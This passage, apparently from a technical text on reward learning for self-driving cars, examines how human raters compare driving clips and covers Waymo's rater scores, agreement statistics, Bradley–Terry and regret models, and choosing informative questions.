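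Longer clips are also harder to remember. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, includes a simulated short-sighted rater who gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps then carry about 65 per cent of the weight and the first ten about 1 per cent. A person with that habit would judge a pass mostly by how it ended. However, Lee and colleagues assumed the figure of 0.9 and did not measure it in people.

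The viewpoint also affects what raters can judge. From above, a rater can judge the gap to the cyclist accurately but may also see a pedestrian whom a parked van hides from the car. A camera view is closer to what the car could know but makes distances harder to judge. Neither view lets the rater feel the car braking. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset of driving comparisons, left comfort out of its analysis because it is subjective and hard to assess by eye.

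### Whom to ask

Passengers feel the braking and are directly affected by how the car drives. Drivers know how traffic behaves, but they are used to being in control. Trained raters are the most practical choice for judging thousands of clips, and a shared set of criteria should make their answers more consistent.

The drawback of this consistency is that whoever writes the criteria decides what matters, and a reward model fitted to the answers learns those criteria. If the instructions already give a minimum gap to cyclists, the team can't learn from the raters' answers how much room people think a cyclist deserves. All three groups also judge from inside the car or from a screen, so the data leaves out cyclists' views unless the team asks them too.

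The simulator study by Basu and colleagues shows how much the choice of question matters. It found that students tended to prefer a more defensive driving style than their own. After each ride, the 15 students rated comfort, safety, preference for everyday use and similarity to their own driving on seven-point scales. The researchers computed a defensiveness score for each style from measurements such as the gap to the car ahead, the distance at which braking began and the speed in turns. They then compared the score for each student's own style with the score for the style that student rated highest.

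The preferred styles were significantly more defensive overall than the students' own (p = 0.012), but the test treated about 60 results from 15 people as separate observations, which probably overstates the evidence. The difference also varied with the task (p = 0.010). In a task where a slowing car forced a lane change, the students on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. Several had driven that stretch more cautiously than the researchers' defensive car. One student, riding as a passenger in a car that replayed their own driving, commented that it left more room than they would have.

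The students preferred whichever style they believed was their own, but this may be partly due to how they were interviewed. They gave both ratings together, so they could have assumed that any ride they enjoyed was in their own style. Even so, asking this group "should the car drive like you?" would have produced misleading answers, because many of them could not recognise their own style. It is safer to show people the driving without telling them whose it is.

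The students also had only four styles to choose from, so the study does not show what they would have chosen freely. *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, by Sajednia, Akash and colleagues, describes the preferred style as depending on the scenario and on how much the user trusts the car. If so, the answers people give on their first ride may not hold after a month.

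### How Waymo's raters grade a path

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a full procedure for grading driving with trained raters. Its dataset, the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving, contains 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road. In one sample of 6.4 million miles, software flagged 0.1 per cent of the driving as unusual, and human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of that.

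The rater first watches the whole recording and decides what the car should have done. The rater then finds the *critical moment*, the earliest frame in which the problem is visible, and writes down the reason for choosing it. The rater is also told to choose a frame in which the car has already begun to respond, for example by braking. Xu and colleagues say this avoids bias from the car's earlier motion. It may introduce a different bias, because a policy tested on that frame receives the car's recent speed and acceleration, which may hint at the right answer.

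A motion-prediction model then proposes up to 64 paths, each five seconds long. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes and keeps a varied selection, usually fewer than 12. The rater chooses three of these. At least one has to be appropriate, and the other two should represent different behaviour that may be worse.

To grade the three paths, the rater can move back and forth through the 20-second scene, which shows camera images, a map and the positions of other road users, with the paths drawn in. Each path starts with 10 points.

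| Criterion | Examples of a fault | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A collision or near miss | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking a traffic law, or failing to respond properly to an emergency vehicle | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Braking necessity | Sudden, needless or overcautious braking | 1 |
| Efficiency | Hesitating, or changing lanes without need | 1 |

The deductions add up, and raters may take off more when a path has several faults at once.

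In the cyclist example, the ranking of the two drives under these criteria depends on how the rater judges the close pass. The car that waits six seconds might lose a point for hesitation and score 9. The close pass scores 10 if the rater thinks a metre is enough room, and 8 if the rater calls it a near miss.

The deductions are also hand-chosen weights, so they share some of the problems of a hand-written reward. A path whose only fault is a collision would lose 2 points and score 8, the same as a path that brakes needlessly and then hesitates. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path, so the path with the collision would pass. In practice, a crash often also involves a late reaction or a broken law, and the rater can then deduct extra points. But crashes reach the bottom of the scale only if raters use their discretion to put them there, and a team should check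 that they did before fitting a reward to the scores.

Song and colleagues object that, without a public rubric, nobody outside Waymo can tell what separates a score of 7 from an 8. The deductions in *WOD-E2E* address part of this objection, but not the part about discretionary penalties.

Waymo released ratings only for the 479 validation recordings. The 2,037 training recordings have none, and Waymo withheld the ratings for the 1,505 test recordings to run a competition. That leaves 1,437 rated paths for fitting a reward model. The raters deliberately chose paths of different quality, so the scores are weak evidence about how well people can tell two reasonable paths apart.

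### The Rater Feedback Score

The *Rater Feedback Score* (RFS) turns these ratings into a benchmark. It measures how close a policy's planned path comes to the three rated paths, checking its position at 3 and 5 seconds. For a rated path with score s, let e be the larger of two ratios, the lengthwise error divided by its limit and the sideways error divided by its limit. The policy's path then receives

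s if e ≤ 1, and s × 0.1^(e − 1) if e > 1.

The area within the limits is the *trust region*. At 3 seconds the limits are 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways, and at 5 seconds they are 7.2 and 1.8 metres. Both shrink at low speed. If the rated path starts at v metres per second, the limits are multiplied by

0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4)/9.6

for speeds between 1.4 and 11. The factor stays at 0.5 below that range and at 1 above it. The calculation takes the best result from the three rated paths at each time, averages the two times, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

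For example, if raters scored a path 8 and the initial speed is 6.2 metres per second, the factor is 0.5 + 0.5 × 4.8/9.6 = 0.75, so the lengthwise limit at 5 seconds is 5.4 metres. A plan that is inside the trust region at 3 seconds scores the full 8 points there. If the plan is 8.1 metres too far ahead at 5 seconds, with no large sideways error, its error is 1.5 times the limit (e = 8.1/5.4 = 1.5), and it scores 8 × 0.1^0.5 ≈ 2.5. The RFS is the mean of the two scores, about 5.3, unless another rated path gives more.

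A policy can do well on RFS and badly on average displacement error (ADE), or the reverse. Xu and colleagues compared the two measures on 19 competition entries and found only a mild correlation. WayNet was among the best on ADE but scored lower than most entries on RFS. HMVLM had a worse ADE than many entries but an RFS near the top.

This shows that the measures differ, but not that RFS is better. Xu and colleagues also report that RFS rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they trained a policy on rare scenes, gave it more cameras and allowed it several attempts at each plan. This is encouraging, because those changes should improve driving. A more direct test would be to ask new raters whether they prefer the plans with higher RFS.

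The floor of 4 removes a lot of information. In one example in *WOD-E2E*, all three rated paths turn left and the policy turns right, yet it gets 4. A plan that exactly follows a path rated 2 also gets 4, as does a sensible plan that resembles none of the three rated paths. A plan that copies a mediocre path rated 5 scores higher than that sensible plan.

The trust region is also wide for a question like how much room to leave a cyclist. Suppose raters give 10 to a pass that leaves 1.8 metres, with the car starting at 12 metres per second. A plan that passes a metre closer, leaving 0.8 metres, is still inside the sideways limit at both times and also scores 10. It would score 10 even if the raters had given the close pass a 5, because RFS takes the best match.

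By 2026 the top published result on Waymo's hidden test was 8.135, compared with a previous best of 8.079. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, achieved it by adjusting how strongly a model's written reasoning steers its planned path. The benchmark averages the scores of eleven scenario categories, and a policy can get a high average despite many failures. A policy that matched a path rated 10 in 69 per cent of scenes and missed every rated path in the rest would also score about 8.14, if the failures were spread evenly over the categories.

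The gap of 0.056 between the two systems is also small. A system's score could fall by that much if a second rater took one more point off the matching path in one scene out of 18. Such differences between raters matter more now that some teams use RFS as a training reward as well as a test.

### Disagreement and missing agreement rates

Two raters may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they have different preferences. Collecting more answers averages out the mistakes but doesn't resolve the differences in preference. If one passenger would wait behind a cyclist and another would pass, a reward function fitted to both passengers' answers may not suit either of them.

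*DriveCritic* contains 5,730 pairs, each with a recorded human path and an alternative. One of its authors labelled all 1,166 pairs in the test set. Where the choice was between keeping to the lane and making progress, the author preferred the human path in 608 of 663 pairs, or 91.7 per cent. Where the paths differed only in progress, the figure fell to 304 of 503, or 60.4 per cent. Whether driving slowly is sensible seems to depend heavily on the scene, and fixed rules handle such questions badly.

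A single annotator's labels are consistent in one sense, but we can't tell from them whether a preference is general or just that annotator's taste. Song and colleagues also refined their guideline during the work and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. These steps make the labels cleaner, but discarding pairs also makes the test easier than real driving, where the car can't skip ambiguous cases.

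These recent datasets give little evidence of how far raters agree. Xu and colleagues describe Waymo's grading in detail but give no agreement rate, Zhuang and colleagues give none for their three raters, and *DriveCritic* can't have one. This gap is serious because the field increasingly reports differences of a few hundredths of a point.

### Hindsight and invisible risk

Waymo's raters watch the entire recording before they choose the critical moment, and they can see what other road users did next. The policy has none of this information. If the cyclist wobbles three seconds after the critical moment, a rater who knows this may call the pass unsafe, though it looked reasonable when the car had to decide. The same plan might have scored 10 if the cyclist had ridden straight.

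Letting raters see how a drive turned out does less harm when the reward function scores what happened and training averages over many drives, because chance events then appear in the data as often as they really occur. It does more harm when people rate a plan in a few hundred scenes, each with one recorded future. A team could measure the effect by stopping the recording at the critical moment, collecting a rating, and comparing it with a second rating collected after showing the rest.

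The recorded future causes another problem because the other road users in it were reacting to what the car actually did. If a candidate path has the car brake instead, the vehicle behind might brake too in reality, but in the recording it carries on and appears to hit the car. The rater therefore has to imagine a reaction that isn't shown.

Crash risk is even harder to judge. Knox and colleagues estimate that a sober 16- or 17-year-old crashes about once in 75,000 km. At 12 metres per second, a five-second clip covers 60 metres, so a policy with that record would crash in about one clip in 1.25 million. No team can show raters enough clips to distinguish this policy from one that crashes ten times as often.

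Raters therefore have to infer the danger from cues such as a small gap or a blind corner. They may spot near misses well, but their answers are poor evidence of whether a manoeuvre goes wrong once in a thousand times or once in a million. Simulation and crash records are better sources for estimating these rates.

### What wrong answers do to learning

Nobody knows the true reward behind a real person's answers, so it is hard to measure how much damage their mistakes do. Lee and colleagues got around this with simulated raters who answer from a known reward. They trained robots on two walking tasks and two tasks for a robot arm, then compared the results with training on the true reward itself. Apart from the short-sighted rater, there were five types:

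- One always prefers the clip with the higher total reward.
- One chooses at random, with better clips more likely to win.
- One gives the right answer but flips it 10 per cent of the time.
- One declines to answer when both clips are poor.
- One calls a pair equal when the totals are close. The threshold is a tenth of what the current policy earns, on average, over a stretch of that length.

Lee and colleagues ran two learning algorithms ten times on each task. Both learned fairly well from the raters who never gave a wrong answer, but often did badly with the random and error-prone ones. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, the algorithms learned better from raters who declared ties or skipped questions than from raters who chose correctly on every pair. Treating each answer as only 95 per cent certain, a common defence against errors, barely helped.

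Raters should have separate buttons for "equal" and "can't judge", because forcing them to choose when two options are nearly tied adds little information and risks a wrong label. At an error rate of 10 per cent, 2,000 answers would include 200 wrong labels.

It is unclear how closely these results carry over to driving. *B-Pref* flips answers on obvious pairs as often as on close ones, whereas an attentive person will seldom prefer a crash to a clean drive. On the other hand, people share biases, such as judging a clip by its ending, that do not average out with more raters. *RIME* (2024), a paper on learning from noisy preferences, also uses simulated raters from *B-Pref*, so it does not settle the question.

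### Checks for a labelling project

A project can measure the reliability of its raters cheaply by repeating some questions. The repeat should come much later, with the left and right clips swapped. Without the swap, someone who always presses "left" looks perfectly consistent. If a rater makes independent mistakes at rate q, the two answers agree with probability

c = (1 − q)² + q².

If a rater makes random errors 10 per cent of the time, their two answers to a repeated question will agree 82 per cent of the time. In general, an agreement rate of c implies an error rate of q = (1 − √(2c − 1))/2. This only detects random slips, since a rater who misunderstands the task will make the same mistake every time.

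Pairs with a known answer, such as a clean drive against one that hits a parked car, can test whether raters are paying attention if the pairs are mixed in with the rest. If raters must get 18 of 20 such pairs right, someone who clicks at random has about a one-in-5,000 chance of passing, while a rater with a 5 per cent error rate passes 92 per cent of the time. The score should not be treated as a measure of label quality, because a rater who passes may still judge close calls poorly.

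For that, at least two people have to judge the same pairs independently. The raw agreement rate can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

The proportions in *DriveCritic* show why correcting for chance agreement matters. If two raters agreed on 85 per cent of the lane-keeping pairs, κ would be only 0.01, because two people who each picked the human path 91.7 per cent of the time without looking at the pairs would agree on 84.8 per cent. On the progress pairs, chance agreement is 52.2 per cent, so the same 85 per cent would give a fairly good κ of 0.69. For ratings from 0 to 10, a statistic that weights each disagreement by its size is more suitable, because a disagreement between 8 and 9 matters less than one between 8 and 2.

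None of this needs a large budget. At 18 seconds a question, a second rater can judge 200 shared pairs in an hour. If the two raters agree on 80 per cent of them, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way. The agreement rate also limits how accurate any reward model can appear. If raters agree 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, even a model that was always right would match a single rater on only about 89 per cent of pairs.

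## Fitting a reward function to the judgements

Raters disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier answers, so a reward model has to predict how likely each answer is. Most work uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives every clip a score R and assumes that a clip's chance of winning a comparison is proportional to e raised to that score:

P(B over A) = e^R(B) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

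Dividing the top and bottom by e^R(B) gives

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(B) − R(A))),

which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, raters pick B half the time. If B leads by 1 point they pick it 73 per cent of the time, and if it leads by 3 points, 95 per cent. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, note that the same rule is a common model of choice in economics and psychology, under the name of the Luce–Shepard choice rule.

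Fitting means finding the reward function that makes the answers people actually gave as probable as possible. If the answers are independent, their joint probability is the product of the individual ones. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimize, the *cross-entropy loss*:

loss = −Σ [y·log P(B over A) + (1 − y)·log P(A over B)].

Here y is 1 if the rater picked B, 0 if the rater picked A, and ½ if the rater called the clips equal. The sum runs over all the comparisons.

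### A linear reward and one update

The simplest reward model is a weighted sum of features. Take two clips and two features. In clip A the car covers 50 metres and brakes at up to 4 m/s². In clip B it covers 42 metres and brakes at up to 1.5 m/s². The current weights are 0.1 per metre and −0.6 per m/s² of peak braking, so

R(A) = 0.1 × 50 − 0.6 × 4 = 2.6,

R(B) = 0.1 × 42 − 0.6 × 1.5 = 3.3.

B leads by 0.7, and the model predicts that a rater will choose it with probability 0.67. The rater does choose B, and the loss on this answer is −log 0.67, or about 0.40. To reduce it, the algorithm moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

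new weight = old weight + step size × (1 − P) × (feature in B − feature in A),

where P is the probability that the model gave to the answer it received. With a step size of 0.01, the weight on distance changes by 0.01 × 0.33 × (42 − 50) ≈ −0.027, and the weight on braking by 0.01 × 0.33 × (1.5 − 4) ≈ −0.008.

| | Weight on distance | Weight on braking | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
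| Before the answer | 0.100 | −0.600 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 0.67 |
| After the rater picks B | 0.073 | −0.608 | 1.24 | 2.17 | 0.72 |
| If the rater had picked A | 0.153 | −0.583 | 5.34 | 5.57 | 0.56 |

The factor (1 − P) makes surprising answers count for more. Picking A would have moved the weights twice as far, because the model had assigned that answer a probability of only 1/3.

The update cut the weight on distance by 27 per cent and barely changed the weight on braking, though most people would guess that the rater objected to the braking. The rater's choice doesn't show which difference mattered. B also covered less ground, and the weight on distance changed more because the difference in distance, 8 metres, is numerically larger than the difference in braking, 2.5 m/s². If four more raters see the same pair and also pick B, the weight on distance drops just below zero, and the reward then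 favours cars that cover less ground. A pair that differs only in distance would correct this, which is one reason to choose comparisons with care.

The choice of units also affects fitting. With distance in tens of metres and a starting weight of 1, the model makes the same predictions, but the same step changes that weight by only 0.27 per cent. Teams therefore rescale their features to similar sizes before fitting. They can also fix the sign of a weight in advance. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) defines each driving feature so that more of it is better and allows no negative weights, so no series of answers can produce a reward function that penalises progress.

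Katz and colleagues also keep a probability distribution over the possible weights instead of a single best guess. Each answer raises the probability of the weights that made it more likely. For example, the weights might be either 0.1 and −0.6 or 0.1 and −0.2, with equal probability. The first pair gives B a 67 per cent chance of being picked, and the second gives it 43 per cent. If a rater picks B, the probability of the first pair rises from 50 per cent to 0.67/(0.67 + 0.43), or about 61 per cent. The spread of the distribution shows how much uncertainty about the weights remains.

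The example's use of peak braking would cause trouble in reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for each step. Peak braking is the maximum over a whole clip, and adding up separate step scores can't produce a maximum. A team that wants to train on this reward has to either replace the peak with a quantity that can be summed over steps, such as squared deceleration, or give the reward function a running record of the hardest braking so far.

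### Hand-picked and learned features

A neural network can replace the weighted sum. It computes a reward for each step from the state and action, and the clip's score is its return, the sum of those rewards. The Bradley–Terry formula and the loss stay the same. When a rater picks B, the update adjusts the network's parameters to raise B's score and lower A's. Christiano and colleagues fitted such networks in 2017, and some more recent reward models build on a pretrained vision-language model.

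A neural network can represent preferences the designer didn't think of. Raters might accept a gap of one metre when the car passes a cyclist at 20 km/h but want two metres at 50 km/h. A reward that sums one term for the gap and one for speed can't express this, because widening the gap from one metre to two adds the same reward at every speed. A designer can add a feature that combines gap and speed, but only after noticing the problem.

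The disadvantage is the number of parameters to fit. Katz and colleagues compromised by keeping four hand-picked features, which measured lane-keeping, speed, heading and distance from another car, and adding one learned by a small network. The network took the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance from the other car, and passed them through 100 hidden units to produce a single number between −1 and 1. It has about 600 parameters, while the hand-picked features need only four weights.

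Fifteen licensed drivers chose which of two paths they would prefer an automated car to take in a simple simulator, where a second car moved from the right lane into the middle one. Each driver answered 100 questions chosen based on their earlier answers, then a standard set of 75. The researchers trained the network separately for each driver on the first 70 answers and used the next 30 for validation. For each driver, they repeated the training 40 times, kept the five networks that did best on the validation answers, and tested those on the standard set.

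The learned feature improved prediction accuracy by 2 to 21 per cent for 14 of the 15 drivers. The gains were small for drivers whose choices the hand-picked features already predicted well, and the one driver whose predictions did not improve had the most accurate predictions at the start. Some of the improvement may have come from readjusting the weights on the hand-picked features, which the researchers also did while training the network. All the test paths scored well under some weighting of the hand-picked features, so the result does not show how the learned feature would score more unusual driving.

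Katz and colleagues then searched 10,000 paths for the one that scored highest under each driver's reward function. With only the hand-picked features, nearly all drivers had almost identical best paths, as Sadigh and colleagues had found in 2017. One driver had often chosen paths that went backwards, and that driver's best path started in reverse. With the learned feature, the best paths varied from driver to driver. They stayed on the road and avoided collisions for everyone except the driver whose accuracy had not improved. The hand-picked features had described this driver better than any other driver, and adding a flexible feature made the best path unsafe.

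A learned feature can only use the information it receives. For one driver, the network gave the same value to being ahead of the other car and being behind it, because its input included the distance between the cars but not the direction. When the researchers added an input that distinguished the two, the network showed that this driver preferred to be in front. The extra input didn't have the same effect for all drivers.

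Katz and colleagues kept the hand-picked features partly so people could still interpret the reward, and they suspected a network alone might need too much data. A Gaussian process is another option. It estimates a clip's score from the scores of similar clips, without assuming a weighted sum. Bıyık develops this approach in his thesis. In the version Katz and colleagues describe, a designer still has to pick the features that determine which clips count as similar.

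### What comparisons leave undetermined

Several reward functions can fit even a large set of honest answers, and cars trained on them would drive differently. The answers only weakly determine the scale of the reward, for example. Multiplying the weights in the worked example by ten still puts B ahead, but raises the predicted chance that people choose it from 67 per cent to 99.9 per cent. The scale of a fitted reward therefore reflects how consistently people answered. If they always picked B, the loss would keep falling as the weights grew, and the fitting would never converge.

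The scale of the learned reward doesn't affect which policy is best unless the team adds a hand-written term. If raters pick B 67 per cent of the time, the fitted gap between the clips is 0.7 points, but if more careful raters pick it 95 per cent of the time, the gap is 2.9. A hand-written crash penalty of 100 would then count for only a quarter as much against the second group's reward as against the first's, though both groups may care equally about crashes. The same applies to a penalty for straying from the reference policy.

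One of the proofs by Knox and colleagues shows that errors in the answers also provide information. A risky overtaking manoeuvre might gain r points half the time and lose 10 points the other half, while staying put scores 0. Overtaking is then worthwhile only if r is more than 10. Raters who see the outcomes and never make mistakes will always rank a successful pass above staying put, and staying put above a failed pass, whether r is 9 or 11. Their answers therefore can't be used to determine whether the car should overtake.

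If raters make mistakes at the rate the Bradley–Terry model assumes, about one in 8,000 would prefer staying put to the successful pass when r is 9, and about one in 60,000 when r is 11. No labelling project could measure rates this low. This is a serious limitation for driving, where many decisions depend on how much progress justifies a small chance of a crash.

Comparisons between clips of equal length also leave an *added constant* undetermined. Adding 2 points to every second of driving adds 20 points to each of two ten-second clips, so the difference between their scores stays the same. Over a whole trip, the constant can change what the car does. Suppose the reward is −1 per second until arrival, with a penalty of 20 for a crash, which ends the drive. A 100-second trip scores −100, so crashing at the start scores higher. With 2 points added to each second, the trip scores 100, which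 is higher than crashing, but a slower trip of 200 seconds scores 200.

Knox and colleagues found that rewards fitted without a remedy for this problem performed very badly in their experiments. One remedy is to include pairs in which one clip shows the end of a drive and the other doesn't. The steps after the end count as zero, so the constant no longer cancels. Knox and colleagues suggest that the problem may also explain why so many researchers make every run of a task last the same time, because a constant then has no effect on which policy is best.

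The answers may also fail to show how the reward is spread over the steps. Suppose raters compare one-second clips of the car near a cyclist, and the reward function deducts 5 points for a second spent too close. Raters who make no mistakes will prefer a second of waiting to a second of squeezing past, whether waiting loses 0.5 points per second or 2. But the car has to wait for six seconds, which loses 3 points in the first case and 12 in the second, while squeezing past takes one second and loses 5. It should therefore wait in the first case and squeeze past in the second. Knox and colleagues give a method for constructing such cases for clips of any fixed length. Longer clips show the whole manoeuvre, but each gets a single answer, so only comparisons with other clips that contain the same wait or the same pass can show how much each contributes to the reward.

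*Regularisation* deals with some of this by adding a complexity penalty to the loss, usually proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. The penalty stops the weights from growing without limit when the answers are perfectly consistent. It also tends to set the constant so that the rewards stay small, and to spread credit evenly over similar steps. These choices make the fitting stable, but they are conventions, because the raters' answers don't support an even spread over an uneven one.

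An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that a team trains on the same task from different random starting points, and often on different samples of the answers. The team can use the average of their scores as the reward and the spread among them as a warning. Five models may all give about 5 points to a pass that leaves 1.8 metres, but their scores for one that leaves 0.3 metres may range from −4 to 6 because no rater saw a pass that close. The team can then collect more answers about close passes, or subtract the spread from the reward so that training doesn't push the car towards them.

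An ensemble can't reveal a mistake that all its members share. If distance and hard braking went together in every clip, all five models may attribute people's judgements to distance when the braking was the cause. This is called reward misidentification. All five models are also based on the assumption that people compare summed rewards, and there is good evidence that people often don't.

### Regret instead of summed reward

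Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car near a brick wall. In one clip, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is about to crash at the start but escapes with a scrape. The first clip contains nothing bad and the second contains a collision, so the first has the higher total reward. Most people would still say the second car drove better.

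Their alternative is that people judge each clip by its *regret*, which measures how far it falls short of the best possible driving. Let V(s) be the highest return that any policy could expect from state s onwards. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)).

A clip of perfect driving has a regret of zero, even if it began in a bad situation. The probability of choosing B over A is the logistic function of regret(A) − regret(B), so the model still has the Bradley–Terry form, with negative regret as the score.

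In the wall example, the two models lead to opposite conclusions from the same answer. Suppose the reward is 0.1 per metre and −2 for a scrape. The car heading for the wall covers 40 metres and scores 4. The car that escapes covers 30 metres but scrapes, so it scores 3 − 2 = 1. A rater picks the car that escapes, even though its score is lower.

Under the summed-reward model, this answer had only a 5 per cent chance, so the reward must be wrong. One update with a step of 0.01 cuts the weight on distance from 0.1 to about 0.005 and slightly reduces the penalty for the scrape. If the algorithm kept the weight on distance at 0.1, it could make the escape the more likely choice only by rewarding the scrape with more than one point instead of penalising it.

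Under the regret model, if the best drive from the first car's starting point is worth 12 points and the crash it can no longer avoid is worth −20, the car's regret is 12 − (4 − 20) = 28. The second car did the best it could, so its regret is zero. The model therefore predicts the rater's choice with near certainty, so fitting it to this choice leaves the reward almost unchanged.

When chance affects what happens on the road, regret measures the quality of the decision and ignores luck. A car that overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody has a high total reward and a high regret. In a third model, *change in expected return*, the score is the sum of rewards plus V(end) minus V(start). This score also depends on where the clip leaves the car, but a lucky outcome raises it. Without chance events, this model predicts the same choices as regret.

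Regret also has a theoretical advantage. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret are enough to identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, even if the raters never make a mistake. The added constant is no longer a problem because a constant that changes the best way to drive also changes the regret of each clip.

The regret model takes more computation because V depends on the reward function, so the algorithm has to re-estimate the best possible driving every time it changes the reward. Knox and colleagues use an approximation that relies on the reward being a weighted sum of features. The regret model also assumes that raters recognise the best driving when they see it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, reports a related problem. In its experiments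 with simulated raters, it was often a mistake for the raters to assume that the machine would act perfectly after the clip ended. For example, steering towards a narrow gap that an expert could get through may be a bad choice for a less capable car.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but a team fits summed rewards anyway. The fitted function then approximates the *advantage* of each action, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. A car that picked the action with the highest advantage at each step would drive well, so the mistake need not ruin the policy. But an advantage also depends on what is likely to happen next on the roads in the data. A team that read it as a reward would misjudge how much people mind a scrape, and would have less reason to trust the function in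 a new city.

### How people actually compare

Knox and colleagues tested the models on people recruited online, who judged short clips of a delivery van in a grid-shaped town. Each move lost at least a point for fuel, though coins could offset the loss. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. The participants learned these rules first, so the researchers knew the true reward. The regret model predicted their choices better than the summed-reward model and led to policies that scored higher on the true reward.

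Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the same game to ask whether people can learn to answer in the way an algorithm assumes. They tried three methods. The first displayed each clip's summed reward or its regret beside it. The second taught people to work out one of these quantities and gave them practice with feedback. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for summed reward and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

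The table shows the percentage of answers each model predicted correctly by always picking the clip with the better total or the lower regret. The control groups did not receive this help.

| Method | Summed reward: control | Summed reward: influenced | Regret: control | Regret: influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity displayed | 48.6 | 75.3 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training, same game | 53.7 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
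| Training, then a new game | 60.0 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Different question | 54.8 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

Regret predicted the control groups' answers better than summed reward every time, by 7 to 15 percentage points, though it still got more than a quarter of them wrong. Showing people the quantity a model uses moved their answers towards that model, and this worked for both models, but it requires knowing the true reward, so real projects can't do it. Training people also worked when they stayed in the same game. When they switched to a new game with a spaceship and different point values, training in summed reward still had a large effect, but training in regret had none. Changing the question had a statistically significant effect only for summed reward. In a version of the game with random teleports, neither of two reworded questions moved people significantly towards the model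 it was meant for.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains the failure with the spaceship. People trained in regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained in summed reward and rated themselves worse at the calculation. They also agreed more with the rule they were taught, at 6.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.8 for the summed-reward group. The control group's answers already fitted regret fairly well, so training had less room to improve the fit.

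In most of the experiments, rewards fitted to the influenced answers produced near-optimal play more often. The main exception was people trained in summed reward in the original game. Their answers followed the model much more closely than the control group's, yet the rewards fitted to them with that model often led to poor play. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the added constant, which the answers didn't determine well because too few of the pairs had one clip that ended early. Results improved when they added 50 such pairs with computer-generated answers.

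These studies were small. Apart from the display experiment, each group had only nine or ten people, and the significance tests treated their hundreds of answers as separate observations. The researchers also removed many participants for failing checks of understanding or attention, including 33 of 60 in the wording experiment. In the training experiment, they removed nine of 19 people from each of the control and summed-reward groups but only one of 11 from the regret group, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

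The grid task also differs greatly from judging real driving. The participants could see the whole map and knew the destination and the points. Someone rating a short clip of real driving has to guess much of this before judging how far the car fell short of the best it could have done.

### Does training change the preference?

Training raters may shape the preferences that the comparisons are supposed to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* that many answers in this kind of research don't reflect genuine preferences. They cite sixty years of findings that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, form preferences on the spot from context, and understand the same question in different ways. If so, teaching raters how to answer may give them the preference. The delivery game offers some support for this worry. People trained in summed reward in the original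 game applied the rule even though they rated their agreement with it at only 4.2 out of 7 on average.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their methods change only how a person turns their reward function into an answer, not the reward function itself. A driver dislikes scraping a wall just as much whether the question is about what happened in the clip or about how good the decisions were. They also considered whether the training had merely taught people the point values better. In that case, the trained group's answers should have fitted both models better than the other groups' answers did, and they didn't. They compare collecting preferences to designing a survey, where every wording, even a vague one, has some influence on the answers.

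The reply is convincing for the delivery game, where the researchers had assigned the point values and could check that people still knew them. Nobody has assigned drivers a value for a metre of space beside a cyclist, so a team can't check whether training changed how much they value it. A team that trains its raters could at least give some of the same pairs to untrained people. If the rewards fitted to the two sets of answers differ on whether the car should wait behind the cyclist, the training has influenced that choice.

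## Choosing questions so that fewer are needed

How much the algorithm learns from an answer depends on which two clips the rater compares. If the car passes a cyclist safely in one clip and hits the cyclist in the other, nearly every plausible reward function predicts the same answer, so the algorithm learns little from it. Many randomly chosen pairs are like this, and their share grows as the algorithm learns. *Active query selection* means estimating how much the algorithm would learn from each possible pair, then asking the rater about the most informative one.

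### Two weights and three questions

Suppose the reward for passing the cyclist is w points for each second saved plus 1 − w points for each extra 10 centimetres of room. The algorithm starts with no information about w except that it lies between 0 and 1. In every pair of clips, the car passes faster in clip A and leaves more room in clip B.

| Question | A saves | B adds | Clips tie at | Rater picks | w then lies between |
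|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 s | 40 cm | 0.5 | B | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 s | 20 cm | 0.25 | A | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 s | 30 cm | 0.375 | B | 0.25 and 0.375 |

The two options in each pair would be equally good to a rater whose trade-off is at the middle of the remaining range, so either answer cuts the range in half. After three answers, the range shows that 10 centimetres of room is worth between 1.7 and 3 seconds to this rater.

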